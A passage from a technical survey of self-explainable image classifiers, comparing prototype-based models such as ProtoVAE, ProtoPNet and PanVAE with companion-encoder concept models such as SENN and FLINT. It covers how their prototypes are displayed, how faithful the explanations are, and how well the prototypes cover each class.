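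The same averaging makes it risky to infer from decoded prototypes which features the classifier doesn't use. Li and colleagues saw that all their car prototypes had the same colour and concluded that the network made little use of colour in recognising the angle. On Fashion-MNIST, where their model scored 89.95%, the decoded clothes had outlines but few stripes or collars, and they concluded that outlines mattered more. Both conclusions are plausible, but a prototype in the middle of a group of red, white and blue cars would probably decode into an average colour whether or not the classifier used colour. Stripes could also vanish because 40 numbers are too few to store them.

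Reconstructions of real images can distinguish between these explanations. If the decoder also loses the stripes when it reconstructs a real image of a striped shirt, their absence from a prototype is no evidence about the classifier. Gautam and colleagues published such reconstructions for ProtoVAE. Both the reconstructions and the prototypes were blurrier on CIFAR-10 than on the four simpler datasets, so the decoder must cause at least some of the blur. Using 20 prototypes per class instead of 3 reduced the blur because each prototype averaged over fewer kinds of image. Increasing the weight of the reconstruction error from 0.1 to 100 also reduced it, making the whiskers visible in drawings of cats. Making the pictures sharper can lower accuracy. On house numbers with a ResNet-18, a model with a reconstruction weight of 10 scored 91.2%, one percentage point below the standard version.

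A sharp picture can also mislead. García-Cuesta and colleagues trained a model with four successive layers of prototypes on handwritten digits. It classified 98.05% of them correctly, but its deepest prototypes decoded into blurred shapes that were almost impossible to tell apart. When they copied these prototypes unchanged into a model with one prototype layer and trained a new encoder and decoder around them, the same vectors decoded into recognisable digits, and so did fixed random vectors. The picture therefore depends on the vector, the encoder and the decoder together. R1 and R2 probably explain the result for random vectors, because these terms make the encoder place images near prototypes that can't move. If so, a clear digit is evidence that training images lie near the prototype, but not that the model derived the prototype from them.

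Even that may not hold for prototypes in empty regions, because a smooth decoder can produce something plausible there. The simplest safeguard is to show the nearest training images beside the decoded picture. Gautam and colleagues did this for several prototypes. One that looked like a 4 with a long bar had three such 4s as its nearest images, and another represented bananas that face left. Blanchard and colleagues counted the images closest to each prototype, which extends the check to the entire set. *Enclosing Prototypical Variational Autoencoder for Explainable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Orglmeister, Bochinski and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of model to the related problem of recognising inputs unlike the training data.

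Gautam and colleagues acknowledge that their global explanations can only be as good as the decoder, and suggest using more powerful generative models. Haselhoff and colleagues combined GdVAE with StyleGAN, a pretrained image generator, and obtained detailed faces of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. *ProDG* (2026) describes a method that uses a strong generative model to create prototype images from the weights of an already trained classifier, without access to a dataset. This protects the privacy of the people in the training images, but it also rules out the easiest check, which is to compare the prototypes with their nearest training images.

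Li and colleagues had already raised an objection to activation maximisation that also applies to powerful generators. Activation maximisation searches for an image that makes part of a trained network respond as strongly as possible. The raw results tend to be grey and unreadable, so researchers add constraints that favour natural-looking images. The final picture then mixes what the network computes with what the constraints supply. A powerful generator is a much stronger constraint, so it could give a bird prototype realistic feathers even if the classifier had stored nothing about feathers.

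A good picture of a prototype also doesn't show how the model uses it. ProtoVAE separated photographs of men and women with 98.2% accuracy, using 20 prototypes for each class, but one of the male prototypes lay among the embeddings of women. Gautam and colleagues suspect that it helps the model to recognise men with long hair, whom no other male prototype represents. The picture alone did not show where this prototype lay, just as the picture of García-Cuesta and colleagues' 0 did not show that it counted towards other digits.

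Decoded prototypes can still help researchers decide what to test. GdVAE's prototypes for smiling and unsmiling faces both looked female, so Haselhoff and colleagues compared the smile classifier's accuracy for men and women. As they expected, accuracy was lower for men (89.9%) than for women (91.1%), but the result for men varied by about 1.4 points between training runs, so the evidence of bias is weak.

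## Companion encoders that learn the concepts beside the predictor

When every prediction passes through the prototypes, the loss terms that keep them readable can reduce accuracy. A companion encoder avoids this by learning the concepts for the explanation while an ordinary classifier makes the prediction.

In *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation*, Parekh, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc (2020) justified using a separate network to learn the concepts by arguing that prediction and interpretation are related tasks with different standards. Both have to be right, but an interpretation also has to be short and make sense to a person. In their model, FLINT, the concept network works from features that the predictor has already computed. Researchers disagree about whether this is enough to make the concepts an explanation of the predictor's decisions.

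### SENN and its changing weights

FLINT's forerunner is SENN, short for self-explaining neural network. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, started from a weighted sum of input features with fixed weights. They replaced the features, which for an image would be pixels, with a few concept scores h_1(x) to h_k(x) from a concept encoder. Another network computes new weights for every image, so the score of a class is

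θ_1(x) · h_1(x) + … + θ_k(x) · h_k(x)

Suppose a handwritten digit scores 0.8 for "diagonal stroke" and 0.1 for "curved base", and the weights for class 7 are 3 and −2. The two concepts contribute 2.4 and −0.2, so the score for class 7 is 2.2.

The sum is easy to follow, but it could be empty. If every concept score were stuck at 1, the weights alone could still produce any class scores, and the explanation would only repeat the output. SENN therefore has a stability penalty,

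‖∇f(x) − θ(x)ᵀ J(x)‖

where ∇f(x) describes how the class score f(x) changes with the pixels, and J(x) how the concept scores change with them. The penalty is 0 if the class score responds to small changes in the image as though the weights were constant. With concept scores stuck at 1, J(x) would be 0, and the model would pay for any response to the image at all.

SENN also has a decoder that rebuilds the image from the concept scores, and a loss term that favours few active concepts. The user sees each concept as the training images that score highest on it. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola mention the distance to a prototype as one possible concept score, and regard their model as a generalisation of Li and colleagues' digit model. On handwritten digits, SENN's accuracy was 99.1% without the stability penalty and 98.7% with the strongest penalty they tried. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 78.6%.

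Parekh and colleagues later tested how much SENN's predictions depend on its concepts by shuffling the concept scores of each image. Accuracy fell by 0.5 points on digits and 0.3 on QuickDraw, but by 17.5 on CIFAR-10. The same test lowered the accuracy of FLINT's interpreter by 74 to 88 points on the four datasets they used. On digits and QuickDraw, SENN's weights must have carried nearly all the information, despite the penalty.

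### How FLINT computes its concepts

In FLINT, f stands for the complete classifier, including its last layer, and g for the interpreter. An image passes through them as follows:

1. The predictor f classifies the image x in the usual way. FLINT keeps the outputs of one or two of its later hidden layers.
2. The companion encoder, a network of about three layers, turns these outputs into J concept scores φ_1(x) to φ_J(x), none of them negative.
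3. A linear layer multiplies the concept scores by fixed weights and adds them up for each class. After conversion to probabilities, this gives the interpreter's own prediction, g(x).
4. A decoder rebuilds the image from the J concept scores alone.

Parekh and colleagues used 25 concepts for digits and for Fashion-MNIST, 24 for QuickDraw and 36 for CIFAR-10. When the predictor f is a ResNet18, it has 11 million weights, and g adds 530,000. Training f and g together took about 10% longer than training f alone.

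Because the weights in step 3 are the same for all images, FLINT can measure how much a concept matters. A concept's contribution to the predicted class is its score times its weight for that class. Dividing this by the largest absolute contribution of any concept gives the concept's relevance, which lies between −1 and 1. If three concepts have scores of 2, 1 and 0.5 and weights of 3, −1 and 4, they contribute 6, −1 and 2, so their relevances are 1, −0.17 and 0.33. A local explanation lists the concepts whose relevance is above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.2, it lists the first and third.

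A concept's relevance for a class is its average relevance over all images that the model assigns to that class. On QuickDraw, 24 of the 240 possible pairs of class and concept had a relevance above 0.2. For each of these pairs, the user sees three training images with high scores for the concept, each next to the result of activation maximisation starting from a dimmed copy of the image. Using these images, Parekh and colleagues found a concept that responded to similar curves in the ears and mouths of dogs and the manes of lions.

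### The loss terms and their schedule

The predictor and the interpreter train together and minimise

classification error of f + β · L_of + γ · L_if + δ · L_cd

with three factors that set the balance between the terms. Writing Φ(x) for the list of concept scores, the terms are:

L_of = −Σ_x Σ_c g_c(x) · log f_c(x)

L_if = Σ_x ‖decoder(Φ(x)) − x‖²

L_cd = Σ_x E(Φ(x)) − E(average of Φ) + η · Σ_x (sum of the scores in Φ(x))

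L_of rewards agreement between the probabilities f_c(x) and g_c(x) for each class c. If f gives two classes probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, an interpreter g that copies them has a loss of 0.50, while one that gives the first class a probability of 1 has a loss of only 0.22. The loss therefore favours matching f's top class over matching its probabilities. Although the predictor f can have any architecture, its training is not fully independent of the interpreter, because f can also lower L_of by moving towards g.

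L_if is the reconstruction error. When Parekh and colleagues left it out, the images with the highest scores for a concept mostly had no visible pattern in common.

L_cd uses the entropy E, which is low when one score stands out and high when all are equal. With four concepts, the scores (5, 0, 0, 0) have an entropy of 0.12, and (1, 1, 1, 1) have 1.39. The first part of L_cd lowers the entropy for each image, so that few concepts are active. The second part raises the entropy of the scores averaged over a batch, so that different images use different concepts. Adding 100 to every score would leave the entropy unchanged, so the last part keeps the scores small.

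These terms do not rule out concepts that just stand for classes. If each class had two or three concepts of its own, every image could activate one of them and the average would still be even. Parekh and colleagues ran into this problem when the companion encoder used the last block of a ResNet18, so they switched to the two blocks before it. But using earlier layers can reduce agreement between f and g. With single layers on QuickDraw, f and g agreed on 78.0% of images at the ninth convolutional layer, 85.6% at the thirteenth and 96.0% at the sixteenth.

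Training often failed when all the loss terms were introduced at once. FLINT therefore trains on classification and reconstruction for the first two passes through the data, then adds L_of in the third pass and L_cd in the fourth. The exact timing matters little unless L_of is added very late. On CIFAR-10, agreement stayed between 93% and 94% (to the nearest point) when L_of was added anywhere from the third to the tenth of 25 passes, but fell to 86.3% when it was added in the twenty-fourth.

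### What FLINT achieved

The table shows test accuracy and, in the last column, the share of images that the predictor and the interpreter assigned to the same class.

| | Ordinary classifier | SENN | FLINT's predictor f | FLINT's interpreter g | Agreement of f and g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.9% | 98.4% | 98.9% | 98.3% | 98.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90.4% | 84.2% | 90.5% | 86.8% | 91.5% |
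| CIFAR-10 | 84.7% | 77.8% | 84.5% | 84.0% | 93.2% |
| QuickDraw | 85.3% | 85.5% | 85.7% | 85.4% | 90.8% |

The predictor lost almost no accuracy. On bird photographs it scored 71.0%, compared with 71.3% for the ordinary classifier, but agreement between the interpreter and the predictor fell to 80.0%. The predicted species was among the interpreter's top five, out of 200, in 96.7% of cases.

Training the two networks together may not be necessary. When Parekh and colleagues froze a trained classifier and fitted only the interpreter, its agreement with the classifier was 98.6%, 92.8%, 89.1% and 90.5% on the four datasets in the table. Joint training clearly improved agreement only on CIFAR-10, where they had also halved the weight of L_of for the frozen version. The frozen version explains the classifier post hoc, but both versions have the same structure after training.

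Parekh and colleagues surveyed 20 people to find out whether they understood ten QuickDraw concepts. Each question showed the pictures for one concept with a written description, and four of the ten descriptions were deliberately wrong. Respondents agreed with the correct descriptions 77.5% of the time and rejected the wrong ones 83.7% of the time. However, Parekh and colleagues chose the concepts and wrote the descriptions, and at least 16 of the respondents had a master's degree or higher in a related technical field. The survey shows that these respondents could usually tell whether a supplied description fit the pictures, which is easier than naming the concept unaided.

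### Which network the explanation is about

If f classifies a drawing as a dog and g classifies it as a lion, the concept scores add up to "lion" and explain a prediction that f did not make. FLINT's definition of an explanation requires f and g to agree, so about one in eleven QuickDraw images and one in five bird photographs have no explanation. Gautam and colleagues objected in the ProtoVAE paper that f is therefore not self-explainable on its own, and that g does not match f well enough to be trustworthy.

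Parekh and colleagues looked at the QuickDraw test images on which f and g disagreed most. On 141 of the 20,000 images, f predicted the correct class but g did not rank it in its top three. The three apples in this group did not look like apples at all. The researchers suggest that disagreement could serve as a warning about f's prediction, but leave this to later work.

The published QuickDraw figures support the idea that f is more likely to be wrong when it disagrees with g. The two networks disagree on 9.2% of images, and at most one of them can be right each time. Since f is only 0.3 percentage points more accurate than g overall, the disagreements where f is right can make up at most 4.75% of all images. So f must be wrong in at least 48% of the disagreements, compared with 14% of images overall.

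Even when f and g agree, the explanation may be wrong. If all the apples in a dataset were red and round, f could recognise them by colour and g by shape. The two would agree on every apple, but the explanation would cite shape when f had used colour. *Debunking Grad-ECLIP* (2026) raises this objection to substitute models in general, and *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found in language models that matching predictions do not imply matching attributions to the input. FLINT's networks share most of their layers, which makes this mismatch less likely, but the shared features may contain both colour and shape, so f and g could still rely on different ones.

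The agreement measure is also lenient. It is computed on a sample of images, whereas *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reserves the term "faithful" for substitutes that equal the original on every input in the domain of interest. It also compares only the top class, while *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) recommends rewarding explanations that reproduce the scores of all classes. A substitute can follow a network closely yet miss what makes it accurate, as *Faithful to What?* (2025) found with linear substitutes in regression tasks. FLINT on Fashion-MNIST may be a mild case, with 91.5% agreement but a 3.7-point loss in accuracy.

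Parekh and colleagues concede that they cannot guarantee complete faithfulness, because f and g differ in their last part. They reply that a user who puts faithfulness first can let g make the decision and use f only for its hidden layers. This answers the objection, and it is why Gautam and colleagues use g in their later comparison of four models. But letting g decide gives up the unconstrained predictor that was the reason for having two networks.

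The loss in accuracy depends on the dataset. In the table, g scores between 0.3 and 3.7 points below f. With ProtoVAE's small encoder, g matched or slightly beat its black-box counterpart on digits and Fashion-MNIST, but scored 79.6% against 83.9% on CIFAR-10 and 82.6% against 86.7% on QuickDraw. *Restyling Unsupervised Concept Based Interpretable Networks with Generative Models* (Parekh, Bouniot and colleagues, 2024) used a ResNet50 and reports that g scored 77.2% on birds and 76.0% on cars, while the original classifier scored 80.6% and 82.3%.

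### Leaving the decision to the classifier

In *A Framework for Learning Ante-hoc Explainable Models via Concepts* (Sarkar, Vijaykeerthy and colleagues, 2021), by contrast, the concept encoder is a single layer on top of the classifier's final features. A further layer predicts the class from the concepts, and a loss term encourages this prediction to match the classifier's, but the model's output is still the classifier's prediction. The table shows the results without concept labels. AwA2 contains photographs of 50 kinds of animal.

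| | Accuracy of the classifier | Accuracy from the concepts alone | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.7% | 90.9% | 99.1% |
| AwA2 | 81.0% | 79.3% | 97.8% |
| CUB-200 birds | 63.1% | 61.5% | 97.5% |
| ImageNet | 65.1% | 59.7% | 90.2% |

The agreement on CIFAR-10 is less impressive than it seems, because each of the model's ten concepts represented features of only one of the ten classes. Sarkar and colleagues attribute this to the classes having little in common. It also resembles FLINT's failure with the last ResNet block. When concepts are nearly class scores, predictions made from them will almost always match the classifier's.

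### Are these concepts prototypes?

A FLINT concept is a function that takes an image and returns a number. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) defines a concept in the same way, with values from 0 to 1, without referring to a point in an embedding space. Measuring an image's similarity to any prototype gives such a function, but the function does not have to come from a prototype.

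Gautam and colleagues nevertheless include FLINT among the prototype-based models, counting weights of the network as its prototypes and a linear layer as its similarity function. For each concept, the companion encoder's last layer multiplies each internal feature by a separate weight. In that sense the concept's weights give it a location in the companion encoder's feature space, though not in the predictor's.

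The same argument turns the weights of any ordinary classifier into prototypes, and it has the same weakness here. Prototypes must represent the data, and FLINT's weights may not meet this condition because no term in the loss draws them towards encoded images. FLINT's decoder also needs all J scores, so it cannot show a single concept as a picture, as ProtoVAE's decoder can with a prototype. Parekh and colleagues instead compared reconstructions with and without a concept. For two cat concepts, the difference suggested that one responded more to the left ear and the other to the right. They warn that this comparison may fail when concepts are entangled.

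### Newer companion encoders

VisCoIN, a 2024 design by Parekh, Bouniot and colleagues, keeps the classifier frozen and uses the interpreter to make predictions. It replaces FLINT's decoder with a pretrained image generator, and a small translator network converts the concept scores into the generator's input. Multiplying one score by 4 while keeping the rest fixed shows, in the generated image, what that concept represents. In one example this enlarged a bird's red eye, but changing another concept's score altered both a squint and a beard. VisCoIN scored 79.4% on birds and 79.9% on cars, closer to the original classifier than FLINT was.

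Parekh and colleagues tested whether the relevant concepts matter by setting them to 0, generating a new image and measuring how far the interpreter's probability for the predicted class fell. With a relevance threshold of 0.1 on birds, the median drop was 0.251 for VisCoIN, 0.004 for FLINT and 0.034 for randomly chosen concepts. On photographs of faces, the drop was 0.267 for VisCoIN and 0.254 for FLINT. FLINT's bird concepts may still be relevant, because the test runs through the decoder. If FLINT's blurred reconstruction of a bird already gets a low probability, removing concepts cannot lower it much.

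*Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) gives each concept a vector as well as a score, and the decoder receives the vector multiplied by the score. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) also uses concept vectors, on top of a frozen network. The length of each vector, between 0 and 1, indicates whether the concept is present, and its direction can express how the concept appears in that image. The final output depends on the image only through these vectors, so setting one to zero removes that concept's contribution. The explanation is faithful to this new output, which need not equal the frozen network's original prediction.

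*DDxBasis* (2026) learns concepts for medical images, without concept labels, from the patch tokens in every layer of a frozen foundation model such as DINOv3. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) applies a similar arrangement to language models, with a second network that answers questions about the language model using a short list of active concepts.

The *Unifying Framework* offers a way to bring the two predictions together. An encoder turns the classifier's hidden features into concepts, a decoder turns the concepts back into hidden features, and the classifier's original last part makes the prediction from these. If the decoder reproduced the hidden features exactly, the prediction would match the original, so any disagreement comes from information the concepts fail to preserve. The user can follow the result by hand only if the decoder and the last part of the classifier are simple.

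## How prototypes explain a whole class

FLINT describes a class through the average relevance of each concept. A model with prototypes can describe a class by showing them, and Gautam and colleagues argue that this makes it unnecessary to examine the entire dataset to explain what the model has learned. Their conclusion rests on four claims:

1. Each class has few prototypes.
2. A person can tell from the display what each prototype stands for.
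3. Together, the prototypes cover the variety within the class.
4. The model uses them to make its predictions.

If all four hold, a user who has seen the prototypes of the class "horse" knows which patterns lead the model to predict that class. The prototypes describe one trained model, not horses in general. Elhadri and colleagues point out that repeated training runs can produce different prototypes.

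### A small set that stays the same

How small a set of prototypes is compared with the training set depends on the dataset. KMEx has five prototypes per digit, so 50 for 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, or one for every 1,200. ProtoPNet has 2,000 for 5,994 training photographs of birds, or about one for every three. Each bird species has ten prototypes and about 30 photographs, which a person could look through in a minute, so the prototypes hardly reduce the amount of material to view. They are useful because they show which parts of the photographs the model compares, which a reader cannot learn from the photographs alone.

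The argument also assumes that the prototypes stay the same from one image to the next. Wang and Wang (2021), in *Self-Interpretable Model with Transformation Equivariant Interpretation*, built a model called SITE in which they do not. SITE encodes an image as a vector z, and a generator network then computes a new prototype G_i(z) for each class i. The class score is the dot product

G_i(z) · z

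Multiplying the two vectors element by element gives the contribution of each element of z to the class score. These contributions add up exactly to the score, so the local explanation is complete. Enlarging them to the size of the image produces a heat map. On CIFAR-10, SITE classified 89.2% of the images correctly, compared with 86.2% for its black-box counterpart.

SITE computes ten prototypes for every image, or 100,000 for the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. It therefore has no single set of pictures that describes a class such as "dog", and a user who wanted an overview of the class would have to go through the images.

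The dot product also puts no limit on what the generator can do. If G_i(z) = g_i(z) · z / ‖z‖², the class score is g_i(z), whatever function g_i is, so the real decision could take place inside the generator. Wang and Wang counter this with a loss term that pulls each generated prototype towards encoded training images of its class. Since this term compares the prototype with randomly chosen images of the class, it is lowest when the prototype equals the class average, which is the same for every input. The more weight the term has, the closer SITE should come to a model with one fixed prototype per class. (Wang and Wang had a different goal, heat maps that move with the object when someone rotates or shifts the image.)

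### Showing a prototype as an image or a box

Users see only a display of the prototype vector, not the vector itself. A decoded image can be blurred or contain invented detail, and the other displays also have faults.

The simplest way to show what a prototype represents is to display the nearest training image, as KMEx does. That image is a real photograph, but it may also contain things unrelated to the prototype. When Gautam and colleagues computed which pixels of a test photograph had matched a bird prototype, they found the head, beak and eyes, but also part of the sky. A reader couldn't tell this from the nearest photograph alone. Showing several of the nearest images narrows down the possibilities, because the prototype probably represents something they share. But if they all show birds against the sky, the reader still can't tell whether the sky is part of what the prototype represents.

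ProtoPNet marks a region of the training image with a box. Chen and colleagues construct it as follows:

1. Compute the prototype's similarity to all 49 latent patches, which gives a map of 7 by 7 values.
2. Enlarge this map to the 224 by 224 pixels of the image by interpolation.
3. Keep the pixels whose values are at or above the 95th percentile, that is, the top 5%.
4. Draw the smallest rectangle that encloses them.

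Five per cent of the image is about 2,500 pixels, while a latent patch nominally corresponds to 1,024, so the box is at least about two and a half times as large as the region it is meant to show. Because the threshold is relative, the method finds a "most activated" region in any test image, even one where nothing resembles the prototype. If the highest values form two separate spots, the box also covers everything between them. It can also include neighbouring positions that had no effect on the similarity score, which depends only on the single best position.

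Large boxes can also make prototypes ambiguous. Elhadri and colleagues show prototypes from a ProtoPNet that separates neighbourhoods with lower house prices from those with higher ones. Each patch contains several elements of a street scene, so users cannot tell which one drives the decision and may assume it is the one they expected.

### A latent patch draws on more than its square

The more serious problem is the position of the box. Enlarging the map puts the box in the right place only if a latent patch describes the square at the corresponding place in the image. But every convolutional layer combines neighbouring positions, so the region that can influence one patch, called its receptive field, grows from layer to layer. With 3 by 3 filters that move two positions at a time, as in Li and colleagues' digit encoder, the field is 3 pixels wide after the first layer, then 7, 15 and 31,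 which is wider than the 28-pixel digit images.

Standard networks for photographs are deeper, so each position in their output can draw on more of the image. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) computes the exact receptive fields of several encoders. VGG19 has the smallest average, at about 70% of the image. Even when the box surrounds a bird's head, the match may have depended on its feet or on the branch.

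Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2021), in *This looks more like that*, replaced the box with a relevance map. Their method, Prototypical Relevance Propagation (PRP), traces a similarity score back through the encoder to the pixels:

1. The best-matching grid position receives the whole score, because no other position influenced it.
2. PRP divides this score among the channels at that position, in proportion to 1 / (squared difference from the prototype + ε). If the squared differences in two channels are 0.01 and 0.04, the first gets about 80% and the second about 20%.
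3. PRP then goes back through the encoder layer by layer and divides each unit's share among its inputs according to their positive contributions, until it reaches the pixels.

The resulting map can highlight separate areas at once. For one stop sign with a sticker, it marked both the sticker and the letters "ST".

PRP follows only positive contributions through the convolutional layers, so its map cannot show which pixels lowered the similarity. The map also depends on the rules PRP's designers chose for dividing the score. PRP is in effect a post-hoc method, which self-explainable models were supposed to make unnecessary.

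### Sanity checks on the displays

In *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023), Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues tested whether the highlighted pixels produce the match. They masked the pixels that a display ranked highest, in steps of 0.1% of the image, up to 2%, and measured how much of the similarity score remained at the original position. If a display highlights the right pixels, the score should fall quickly.

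The table compares three displays for ProtoPNet and ProtoTree by the average share of the score that remained after the masking: the enlarged similarity map, PRP and SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad measures how strongly the score reacts to each pixel and averages the result over several noisy copies of the image. Before enlarging the similarity map, ProtoTree sets every value except the highest to zero. The figures are for the prototypes' own training images, with a ResNet50 as the encoder.

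| Model and images | Enlarged map | SmoothGrad | PRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, cropped birds | 39.0% | 37.0% | 31.0% |
| ProtoPNet, cars | 45.5% | 34.0% | 30.5% |
| ProtoTree, birds | 98.0% | 90.5% | 76.5% |
| ProtoTree, cars | 96.0% | 87.5% | 75.0% |

For ProtoTree, masking the area highlighted by the enlarged map had almost no effect. The gap is much smaller for ProtoPNet on birds, probably because Xu-Darme and colleagues had cropped those photographs to the bird, so even a poorly placed highlight was likely to fall on it.

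They also used outlines of the birds to count prototypes that seemed to show only background, defined as having less than 5% of the highlighted pixels on the bird. With the enlarged map, 35.4% of ProtoTree's prototypes seemed to be background, compared with 8.7% with SmoothGrad and 0.5% (a single prototype) with PRP. For ProtoPNet with the same encoder, the figure was between 1% and 2% with all three displays.

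The ProtoTree path for the white-breasted nuthatch includes a patch of sky, but the tree may therefore not have relied on the sky, because the display may have missed the bird. Even with PRP, however, 10% of the prototypes in a ProtoPNet with a VGG19 encoder seemed to be background. The VGG19 was pretrained on ImageNet and the ResNet50 on nature photographs, so the difference between them could come from either the network or its pretraining.

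The masking also helps interpret the figure of 70%, because a receptive field contains every pixel that could influence a patch, and most of them may have little effect. When Xu-Darme and colleagues extended the masking to 10% of the image, removing less than 2% of the pixels cut the average similarity below a fifth for ProtoPNet with a ResNet50. For ProtoTree, and for ProtoPNet with VGG19, it took about 7%. A prototype can therefore depend on a small area, though not necessarily the one in the box.

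### Encoders and losses that keep the location honest

One remedy is to limit the encoder's receptive field, the area of the image that each patch can draw on. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* does this so that each prototype corresponds to a known region of pixels. A field that is too small can reduce accuracy, so the paper looks for a middle range that still isolates recognisable parts. An exact location isn't necessarily a meaningful one, though. The paper's model, PixPNet, had the lowest score for matching real bird parts in Lin and Wright's comparison.

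*Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (2023) measures how much a prototype's response changes when the background changes. If the highlighted region contained everything that mattered, the response would stay the same. TesNet did better than ProtoPNet on this test, and the paper suggests this is mainly because TesNet measures similarity with a dot product instead of a distance. As a remedy, the paper changes the training by adding a loss term that compares the highlighted region in the full image with the highlighted region in a copy where everything outside the original region is masked. Elhadri and colleagues caution that the measure may not work for more complex comparisons, such as those between several models or ensembles. They also describe ProtoPFaith, which replaces enlargement with Shapley values, a game theory method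 that here divides a score fairly among the pixels.

Sivaprasad, Kangin and colleagues (2025), in *COMiX*, changed the encoder itself. They use a B-cos network, whose layers compute

‖x‖ · ‖w‖ · |cos(x, w)|^B · sign(cos(x, w))

for an input x and weights w. For any given image, all the layers together then act like a single matrix multiplied by the pixels. Each row of the matrix belongs to one feature, and multiplying its entries by the pixel values gives contributions that add up exactly to that feature. The map needs no choice of propagation rules, because it comes from the forward calculation.

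COMiX uses these features to classify an image by comparing it with training images. It first uses the nearest training image to choose a provisional class, then selects the features that are most informative about that class. For each of these features, it retrieves the training images with the closest values, and it predicts the class by a vote over their labels. Insertion tests reveal an image's pixels in order of their supposed importance and track how quickly the model's score recovers. On ImageNet, Sivaprasad and colleagues report a C-insertion score 48.82% better than the best earlier method's.

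COMiX falls between ProtoPNet and SITE in how globally it explains a class. It uses a fixed set of features for each class, but the training images that illustrate them change with every test image.

### Do the prototypes cover the class?

A set of prototypes can be displayed perfectly and still leave out part of a class. To test this, Gautam and colleagues trained several models to separate male from female faces in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and varied the number of prototypes. Each photograph has 40 yes-or-no attribute labels, but the models were trained only on the one that records whether the person is male. The researchers represented each prototype by its nearest training image and counted how many of the 40 attributes the set captured.

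ProtoPNet captured 32 attributes with 12 prototypes, and adding more prototypes did not increase that number. FLINT captured fewer attributes than the other models with both the smallest and the largest number of prototypes. When Gautam and colleagues kept each model's embedding space but replaced its prototypes with k-means centres, the number of captured attributes rose steadily with the number of prototypes, and FLINT gained the most. The embedding space therefore contained information about the missing attributes that the learned prototypes did not represent.

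Another test compared how attributes correlate with one another across the prototypes and in the training set. ProtoPNet's correlations differed most from those in the training set. The correlations for ProtoVAE and for KMEx with an ordinary ResNet34 came closer to the training set's as the number of prototypes grew.

These counts are a generous measure of coverage. An attribute that 5% of people have would appear at least once among 40 randomly chosen faces about 87% of the time, so a random sample would also score well. A prototype whose nearest image shows a man in a hat also does not necessarily represent hats. The experiment is better evidence of what ProtoPNet and FLINT miss than of what KMEx captures.

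### Spreading prototypes over a class on purpose

K-means places its centres where it can reduce the total squared distance to the data, so a small subgroup may not get one. Kjærsgaard, Boubekki and Clemmensen (2024), in *Pantypes*, designed PanVAE to represent such groups. They kept ProtoVAE's architecture and replaced its orthonormality term with

(1/K) · Σ_k 1 / √det(Φ_kᵀ Φ_k)

where K is the number of classes and the columns of Φ_k are the prototypes of class k, which they call pantypes. The square root of the determinant is the volume of the box-like shape that these vectors span from the origin. For the prototypes (1, 0) and (0, 1), this volume is 1 and so is the loss. For (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which are closer together, the volume is 0.8 and the loss 1.25. If the two coincide, the volume is 0 and the loss becomes infinite.

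Unlike ProtoVAE's term, this one sets no preferred distance. Doubling both vectors to (2, 0) and (0, 2) lowers the term to 0.25, so it keeps pushing prototypes outwards until the other loss terms counteract it. It also measures spread from the origin rather than between prototypes. Two prototypes at (1, 0) and (10, 0) are far apart, but they lie on the same line through the origin, so they span no volume and the term is infinite.

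For the bag class in Fashion-MNIST, Kjærsgaard and colleagues took the 100 images nearest to each of the five prototypes and drew one outline around them all. PanVAE's outline covered 77% of the area of the whole class, and ProtoVAE's covered 33%. They measured these areas on a two-dimensional map of a 256-dimensional space. Such a map distorts distances, and a few outlying images can greatly enlarge an outline. But PanVAE's decoded digits also looked more varied, with separate prototypes for 1s that lean left, lean right or have a horizontal base.

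The most interesting test used about 20,000 face photographs from the UTK Face dataset, in which 23% of the people are White men and 9% are Black women. The table gives averages over three training runs.

| | ProtoVAE | PanVAE |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, everyone | 95.08% | 95.42% |
| Accuracy, White men | 96.35% | 95.21% |
| Accuracy, Black women | 91.67% | 94.90% |
| Gap between the two groups | 4.69 points | 0.32 points |
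| Racial diversity of the prototypes (entropy) | 1.26 | 1.43 |

PanVAE nearly closed the gap, mostly by classifying more Black women correctly, but it also misclassified more White men. Kjærsgaard and colleagues say this trade-off is usual when a model represents groups more evenly, and that the choice should depend on whom the model is for.

The pantypes paper also states that the loss term enforces visual variety in general and does not specifically target race. If background or pose varies more than skin tone, the pantypes may spread over backgrounds and poses instead. The paper therefore uses a version of the dataset with cropped and aligned faces.

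Pushing prototypes outwards can also push them outside the data. Kjærsgaard and colleagues use this to choose the number of prototypes. They remove any pantype that is never the most similar one to a training image, which eliminated one of the pantypes for the digit 9. Blanchard and colleagues found noise among PanVAE's prototypes of house numbers, which is why a user should see the prototypes only after such pantypes have been removed.

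### Background prototypes and shortcuts

A prototype that shows background may be the most informative one in the set, because it may mean the model has found a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. For example, 15% to 20% of the horse photographs in PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection, carry a photographer's watermark. Gautam, Höhne and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet on this collection and examined the horse prototypes. The ordinary heat map for one of them covered the lower left corner, which contained both grass and text. Prototypical relevance propagation (PRP) assigned most of the relevance to the text. Other prototypes responded to the horse's mouth, its legs or the presence of a rider.

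Elhadri and colleagues show a similar case from medicine. A PIP-Net that classified skin lesions had a prototype for coloured patches, which appeared only in images of benign lesions. A user can suspect the model after seeing this prototype once, whereas heat maps of single predictions would reveal the problem only if they included images with the patches.

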